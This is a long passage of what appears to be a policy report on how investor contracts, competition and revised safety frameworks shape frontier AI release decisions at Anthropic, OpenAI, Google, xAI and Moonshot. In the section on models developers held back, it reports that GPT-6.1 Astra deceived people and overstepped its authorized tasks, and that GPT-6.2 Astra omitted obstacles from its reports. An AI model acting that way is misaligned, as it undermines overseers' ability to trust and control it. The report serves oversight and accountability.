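| Microsoft building AGI itself | Restricted | Allowed, alone or with other companies |

OpenAI gained some freedom, because Microsoft could no longer claim the first chance to supply OpenAI's new computers. But the nonprofit board can no longer keep OpenAI's most advanced systems from Microsoft by declaring that they are AGI, as the old contract allowed. The panel must now agree with the declaration, and Microsoft keeps its access to the models even then. The announcement doesn't explain who judges whether the safety guardrails are appropriate. If OpenAI's safety committee halted a release, Microsoft might already have a copy of the model, and the published terms don't make clear whether the halt would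 bind Microsoft too.

The two companies also remain financially close. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of the $34 billion in costs on an OpenAI financial statement went to Microsoft. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI's signed contracts for computing power at $730.4 billion, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the terms for cancelling most of them. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how much it would still owe if it held back a model and needed less computing power.

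### Anthropic's supplier-investors

Anthropic spreads its dependence over more companies. It trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so it could move some work elsewhere if one supplier became difficult. But it has promised to pay several of these companies whether or not it needs their computers.

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, according to the amended filing for its share sale (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It owes this money "regardless of actual usage" and can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The chip company Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic and accepts notes, a form of debt, in place of the rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9%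 interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

| Supplier | Stake after the listing | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Financing still on offer in the filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion, by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion, if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions |
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion, by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps as computing capacity arrives |
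| Broadcom | About $1 billion of stock, bought at the listing | Quarterly rent on leased equipment | Up to $42 billion in notes, only for the rent |

Google's and Amazon's agreements cap their stakes at 14.99% and 12% respectively. The caps offer limited protection, because each investor can waive its own cap, and Amazon's stake ended up above 12%.

Google's financing has the most direct connection to a release decision, because Google can defer part of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls below a target. Anthropic says it has always exceeded its targets, but it blacked out the figures in the published contract, so outsiders can't work out whether holding back a model for three months, or for a year, would put the money at risk.

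Under Broadcom's terms, notes that Anthropic issues normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if it issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

These suppliers don't necessarily want Anthropic to hurry. Google collects its minimum payment whether or not a model comes out on time. As a stockholder it would like the extra profit from an on-time release, but as the maker of the rival Gemini models it might welcome a delay. The pressure therefore comes mostly from Anthropic's own budget. The final prospectus lists roughly $900 billion of commitments, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than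 Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

Anthropic can currently afford a short delay to one model, but it might not be able to afford a long pause in selling new ones. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale. Together that would cover three and a half years of bills at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue, but little more than a quarter of the full $900 billion.

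SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic with computing capacity and owns the rival developer xAI, has an easier way to apply pressure. Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX, but after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity for any reason. The same clause would let Anthropic stop paying for computers it no longer needed if it decided to slow down.

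Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic's safety commitments therefore appear untested by pressure from its suppliers.

### Gulf investment

Anthropic changed its position on which investors it would accept. In early 2024, when investors were bidding for Anthropic shares that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX had owned, the company ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds, CNBC reported. In July 2025, Wired published a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

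Amodei admitted that seeking investment from the Middle East would probably enrich dictators, and said he wasn't thrilled about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier of AI. Rivals were already taking the money. He still opposed building large data centres there, which he considered more dangerous than accepting investment because they would give the region's governments control of the hardware.

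He also said that an investor who may join the next funding round could have some "soft power" even without a board seat, because the company would hesitate to disappoint it. His answer was to accept purely financial investments and refuse any investor who asked for more.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and Anthropic later listed MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the investors in its Series H round. There is no public evidence that either investor has asked Anthropic to change a safety policy.

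Amodei's argument was stronger when he made it than it looks now. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic was spending about twice its revenue on computing, so refusing Gulf money might have left it far behind. By October 2026, it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. It could probably have done without the Gulf's share, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2025, and the early money may have helped it grow.

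This is best classed as a weak example of a rewritten commitment. Anthropic had taken a position on Saudi money but hadn't published a rule against Gulf investors. Amodei was unusually frank with staff about the downsides, but the public saw his message only because someone leaked it.

### Chinese-controlled customers

Two months after that message, in September 2025, Anthropic gave up revenue for a related principle by barring any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it doesn't sell its products. Its terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic argued that China's government could force such companies to share data or help its military and intelligence services.

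An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026, Amodei put the figure at "several hundred million dollars". A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time of the ban, a real sacrifice for a company that was losing money.

The ban also had commercial benefits. Anthropic worried that Chinese developers would train competing models on Claude's answers, so some of these customers could have become rivals. The ban also helped the company's reputation in Washington, at least for a while. The estimate of lost revenue and the account of the motives both come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check how much those customers would have spent.

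Still, Anthropic kept a commitment when it tightened a use restriction, even though leaving the loophole open would have earned it more money in the short term. It gave up much less by doing so than it seemed likely to lose by refusing Gulf investment in 2025, when Amodei thought the company might need that investment to stay at the frontier.

### Other private customers

There is little public evidence of large private customers asking AI developers for safety exceptions. The clearest case of such a customer bypassing a safety check is Microsoft's test in India, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's investor and supplier. No similar case is public in which a bank, drug company or software firm asked a developer to waive a named safeguard and the developer either agreed or lost the contract.

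Business customers seem to dislike some of the terms. Keeping customers' data for a while can help a developer detect misuse, but many companies want it deleted at once. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention on Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. This is evidence of a complaint that might reduce sales, but it doesn't show that a particular buyer demanded an exception.

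Private customers may often ask for exceptions, but they negotiate under confidentiality agreements. A developer that granted an exception would have little reason to announce it and more reason to publicize a refusal, as Anthropic did with its Chinese-controlled customers. The known cases therefore probably make developers look firmer than they are.

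## What published safety frameworks commit a developer to

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by May 2024. In these frameworks, the companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen their safeguards as those abilities grow. All three have since revised their frameworks to take into account competitors who do less.

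### From a test to a decision

A framework starts by listing abilities that could lead to a catastrophe and setting a capability threshold for each. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, a model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tests its models for this ability. For models that reach the threshold, it promises classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, and security controls against theft of the weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead.

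Testers will underestimate a model's abilities if they don't work hard enough to draw them out. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the public log of its safety policy's versions that some of its 2024 tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

### Three frameworks compared

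The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised in February and September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it promise whatever rivals do? | Regular risk reports, and protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as today's | Testing, and safeguards stronger than those of any rival it cites as a reason to relax | Very little |
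| Who decides that a model has met a threshold? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can allow an exception? | The same two people, but the board and the trust must approve if the case depends heavily on rivals' conduct | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
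| Who can amend the text? | The board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive, after advice from the safety group | The company, without outside approval |
| What if a rival releases first? | It can go ahead, but must explain the comparison in its risk report | It can lower its safeguards, on stated conditions | It may reconsider whether to follow the framework |

Anthropic's firmest promises are about procedure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, show the full version to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report breaches, and, about once a year, pay for an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. It puts its more ambitious targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and says they are "not hard commitments".

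The policy also gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a direct veto in one situation. If the argument that rivals would create much of the same risk anyway plays a major role in Anthropic's case for going ahead with a risky model, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the two executives decide and tell the board and the trust afterwards. The executives also approve the report's reasoning, so they have a lot of influence over whether the veto applies. The board could remove the veto after consulting the trust, without needing its consent, although the trust can elect most of the board.

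OpenAI's chief executive has similar authority under its framework. The Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check because it can halt a release even when the model satisfies the framework.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 version of its framework lets the company release a model that has reached a threshold only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't assign that decision to a named executive. The February version said that the company's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. Because some developer will probably always do less, outsiders would find it hard to show that Google DeepMind had broken its commitments.

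### How Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the policy committed Anthropic to a pause only indirectly, by saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models grew more powerful faster than the safeguards improved. Employees seem to have taken this seriously. One longtime critic says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew tie him up before they sailed past the sirens.

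Anthropic's log and changelog show that later revisions made some rules looser and others stricter.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests at least every six months, up from three; a general argument replaces fixed tests and numerical safety margins | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
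| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause if safeguards fall behind | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees see the full Risk Report; a narrower threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something |

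The stricter rules listed for 2026 all concern disclosure and review. None restores a requirement that Anthropic have a safeguard in place before it trains a model.

Anthropic has also loosened some requirements at awkward times. Before version 2.0, it ran one round of tests three days late. It then doubled the interval between tests, explaining that a three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. Version 2.2 made a Level 3 standard easier to meet, and it took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the danger at Level 3 came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, so a few employees who might steal the model hardly affected the risk.

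The biggest change also came as Anthropic's models were approaching an older threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much more demanding. Under them, for example, a developer whose AI can automate research should be able to argue convincingly that even teams backed by the most capable states couldn't steal the model, and that its own chief executive couldn't bypass the rules on the model's use. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

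Anthropic does promise to delay its models in two situations, both involving AI that has crossed the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safety or wait until it can.

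The two promises don't cover the situation that competition is most likely to produce. Suppose four rivals are about to build such a model, and three have excellent safeguards but the fourth is careless. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because of the one careless rival.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, and version 3.1 of its policy made this clearer. But *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that a prediction market's probability that the policy would ever cause a pause fell from roughly one in three to about 2%, dropping at each revision.

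### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could release only models that scored medium or below, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework changed the test to whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for its ability. A model with "High" ability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. A new clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area where another developer has released a model with "High" or "Critical" ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards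 must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI reasons that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a free model will explain how to attack a power grid, blocking the question in ChatGPT mostly sends attackers to the free model. But some attackers might not know about that model or be able to run it, so the safeguard could still prevent some harm.

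The last condition still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. If its filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped 30% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI's own executives judge whether the company has met it, though OpenAI must publicly announce the adjustment.

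Anthropic's promises about competitors depend on the safest of them, since it must match its rivals if they all have strong protections. OpenAI's clause can let it lower its requirements after one reckless release by a competitor. The difference may be small in practice, because a single careless competitor also frees Anthropic from its duty to delay.

### Why promise less?

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if one stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer that stopped also loses its best models for safety research and probably some of its influence over regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

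*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, largely accepted this argument. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place, and thought it better for the company to be honest about the limits of its commitments than to make a promise it wouldn't keep. GovAI also worried that the many developers who had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might loosen them now that Anthropic had called its own commitments unrealistic.

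The objection is that the promise to pause lapses just when the public needs it. A developer would be tempted to break such a promise mainly when rivals could gain ground during the pause. Without serious rivals it would lose little by pausing, so a commitment that lapses when a competitor is close mainly covers cases where the company might have paused anyway.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. This report classes the commitment to pause as rewritten, because the 2023 text had always allowed revision and Anthropic withdrew the promise by publishing a new version. That may be little comfort to an engineer who turned down a job elsewhere because Anthropic would stop if it had to, and who can't get those years back.

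The collective action argument is a good reason to allow exceptions to the rule, but it doesn't require a company to drop it. Anthropic admitted in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the duty to pause and let the board and the trust suspend it publicly when they could name the rival and explain why waiting would make things worse. The trust's veto over arguments based on rivals is part of such a system. But without a duty to pause, the executives can often go ahead without making such an argument.

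### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Version 3.4 of its safety framework gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

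Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which makes its training nine times as effective. To double that rate, it must make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If its computing power still only triples, its algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

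Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so their research speeds up less than their thinking does. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement with the same computers takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra put the speed-up needed by late 2026 at very roughly tenfold, because the easy discoveries run out faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI was making them about 12 times as productive.

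Anthropic had changed this definition repeatedly. In April it clarified that the definition referred to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that progress at a steady or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The July revision took effect five weeks before the company reported that its models hadn't reached the threshold. The narrower definition didn't prevent Anthropic from declaring four months later that they had, though the timing of the revision could look like an attempt to avoid that declaration.

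In a May review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

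METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The August statement may have been literally accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold.

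On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic's pace, based on 11 weeks of work and interviews with roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though the lower estimates leave room for doubt.

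Anthropic told investors in a filing on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it filed another amendment saying that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the 10 November filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

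METR's findings may have influenced the decision, but the 2 November filing shows that Anthropic was considering it before the findings came out. Relying on expectations also has a safety advantage, because a company that waited for proof might not act until several more generations of AI had arrived.

Under the policy, the declaration triggered a list of plans but did not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing anything. The plans include ambitious security research, which Anthropic had started by April, and detailed logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of sabotage. Anthropic also plans to test its models' values more systematically and to become better than outsiders at finding ways around its safeguards. The policy sets no deadline for finishing this work.

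The consequences might have been greater under the 2025 version, in which Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That version had a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development, but the definitions differ, so the same evidence might not have met the older threshold.

The declaration also did not clearly trigger either promise to delay. The first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor close to having one is safe, which would be difficult to get without access to their laboratories.

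Outside review is the most definite consequence of meeting the threshold. The policy requires a full review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic could try to avoid this requirement by arguing that the company has met the threshold but no individual model has. That argument would be weak, because in its list of plans for this threshold Anthropic promises an outside review in any case. The next Risk Report is due by about mid-February 2027.

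METR could check more than any other outsider. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it question researchers, but could refuse individual requests. METR never tried the unreleased models and didn't ask to. Anthropic chose which evidence the public saw but didn't control METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

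That reason is fairly convincing, since publishing methods for speeding up AI progress would work against reducing the danger from it. These terms were also better than those of an earlier review of a different part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions.

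The public can't repeat METR's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included.

Anthropic's board, its trust and at least 200 of its employees see the unredacted Risk Reports. The trust can also demand another outside review and must approve the reviewer. The yearly compliance check is less useful here because it covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, and the chief executive could follow them all and still be wrong about the risk.

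## Whether release commitments have held against competition

Developers have often rushed testing or published safety reports late when a rival was close behind. In 2026 several also held back models, though this put them at some disadvantage. But in most of those cases no published commitment clearly required the delay, and executives seem to have made the decision.

### What the audits can measure

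Two sets of voluntary promises cover most of the large developers. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test models before release, involve outside testers, and publish reports on significant new models. Nine more companies joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Four more signed afterwards.

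The 2025 study in which companies averaged 53% covered the White House promises. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered the Seoul promises by grading the frameworks that companies published after the summit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts grade the developers themselves.

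| Audit | What it grades | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study, 2025 | 16 companies on eight promises | A rubric applied to public disclosures | 53% on average, but 17% for securing model weights |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 12 safety frameworks | 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries | Scores from 8% to 35% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Eight developers | 35 indicators, graded by eight experts | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D or D− for the rest |

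Twenty companies signed the commitments in Seoul, and Stelling and colleagues found safety frameworks from twelve of them. Publishing a framework was the only commitment that anyone could check, and about 40% of the signatories had apparently not done it.

The scores are weaker evidence of how companies behave. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company could score well with an excellent framework that it ignored. Their standard was also high enough that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The Index covers more than documents, but its graders rely on public information and companies' survey answers. None of the three audits could check the most important Seoul promise, to withhold a model that is too dangerous, because checking it would require internal test results and a record of who saw them before the launch.

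OpenAI ranked first in the White House study even though it had rushed the safety tests of a major model a year earlier. This was possible because companies get credit in a disclosure audit for publishing test results, and such an audit can't easily show whether the testers had enough time.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the team testing for catastrophic risks had to finish in one week, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

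The Wall Street Journal later reported that a fuller analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's report on the model, published in August, rated its persuasion risk as "medium". The framework then in force allowed the company to release a model at that level, so the fuller analysis probably wouldn't have blocked the launch.

OpenAI tested the model, so it kept its promise as written. But a test works as a safeguard only if a bad result can delay the launch. With the party already planned and Google's event a day away, the testers would have needed very alarming results to get a delay, and they had only a week to find any.

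The time allowed for testing seems to have shrunk further as competition grew. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests. This makes testing more efficient, but automated tests mostly find dangers somebody has already thought of.

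No public evidence shows that OpenAI's board reviewed the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release, two weeks after the launch.

### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model. It published no safety report at the time, saying that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. But the public could use the model within days. Google published a six-page report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and critics complained that it contained very little about dangerous abilities.

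In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The case against Google is clearer under its White House promise to publish reports on significant public releases. A model that millions of people can use has been released in the ordinary sense, so Google seems to have broken this promise, though only briefly. Google could reply that the promise never defined "release". OpenAI had made a similar argument in April 2025, when it launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

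Google has not said who approved the March launch, or whether any of its internal safety bodies objected.

xAI was later still. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline, but the draft applied only to future models that weren't yet in development. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May, and missed that date. On 9 July it released Grok 4, then among the strongest models in the world, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized this publicly. The report and the finished framework both came out on 20 August, 42 days after the model. xAI did better in November, when it published a report alongside Grok 4.1.

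An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities before release. If so, competition is a poor explanation for withholding the results, because testing takes more work than writing up the results, which takes a few people a few days. Carelessness or bad-looking results would explain it at least as well.

A more harmful failure followed in January 2026, when Grok's image editor would undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the editor produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. xAI had released a tool that made sexualized images of children, which its own usage policy already prohibited. The company first limited the tool to paying subscribers. Days later, with regulators in several countries investigating, it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.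 xAI's framework had no threshold for this kind of harm, since it dealt with weapons and loss of control.

Elon Musk controls xAI, and no independent committee is known to have had a say in any of these releases.

### Models that developers held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it generally. The model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so Anthropic first gave it to about a dozen large technology and security companies, and to about forty organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, whereas the government imposed the later export order on Mythos and Fable.

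Anthropic's report on Mythos stated that the company's safety framework did not require it to restrict the model's release. The people who chose to restrict it deserve credit, but their decision also shows a weakness in the framework, which had no rule covering a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell widely. Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release, but nobody has said publicly whether the board voted on it.

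It is hard to measure how much Anthropic sacrificed. It gave up sales to millions of customers, but it charged its partners for heavy use, won a lot of attention, and may not have had enough computing power to serve everyone anyway.

OpenAI held back a model at a worse moment for the company. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

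This is probably the best public example of a test stopping a launch. The model was finished and had a release date, and OpenAI's competitors kept releasing theirs. But OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark for these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied an existing rule or made a judgment about one bad model. Also, California's attorney general was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, which gave OpenAI strong legal reasons not to sell a model that ignored its limits.

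The delay was also short, with OpenAI releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI had apparently gone back to roughly the standard of the model it was already selling.

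It isn't known whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the model shelved, approved the decision or heard about it afterwards. Only a company executive explained the decision in public. The committee's chair had testified in May that the committee had twice asked for a delay, so a formal request is plausible, but a safety team that expected such a request might have stopped the model before the committee made it.

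Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain.

That is a modest safeguard, and a model that scores 81% can still help an attacker a great deal. But the method suits a company that lets people download its models. Once the weights are public, users can remove a filter and the developer can't recall the model, whereas restoring missing knowledge requires finding the right material and training on it. Moonshot isn't one of the Seoul signatories, and there is no sign that an outside body required the safeguard. It also measured and published the safeguard's drawbacks, which larger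 companies rarely do.

### What Anthropic stopped in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei asked Congress to slow the whole industry down and listed what Anthropic had started to do by itself. He said these actions demonstrated belief in the rules he wanted. Three of them limit what Anthropic does with its models.

| Decision | What stops | What can continue | When it ends |
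|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next generation of models, from November to January at the earliest | Other research | When Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Training and internal use | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| 14-day wait | Using a newly trained frontier model for research to make later models more capable | That research with older models, and other uses of the new one | After 14 days, though the wait may grow |

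News coverage sometimes confused Anthropic's first two decisions. One was a six-week delay for a model that hasn't begun pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. The other was a pause, with no date attached, on releasing models that are further along. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly applied the six weeks to a model's public release.

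Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time, and would use the weeks to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted this. Anthropic had paused some releases for a more specific reason: it had found that its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also earlier limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

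The 14-day wait is a small version of a rule that Amodei wants to see in law. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build successively better models while people understand less and less of the process. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) describes Anthropic's own version as an experiment.

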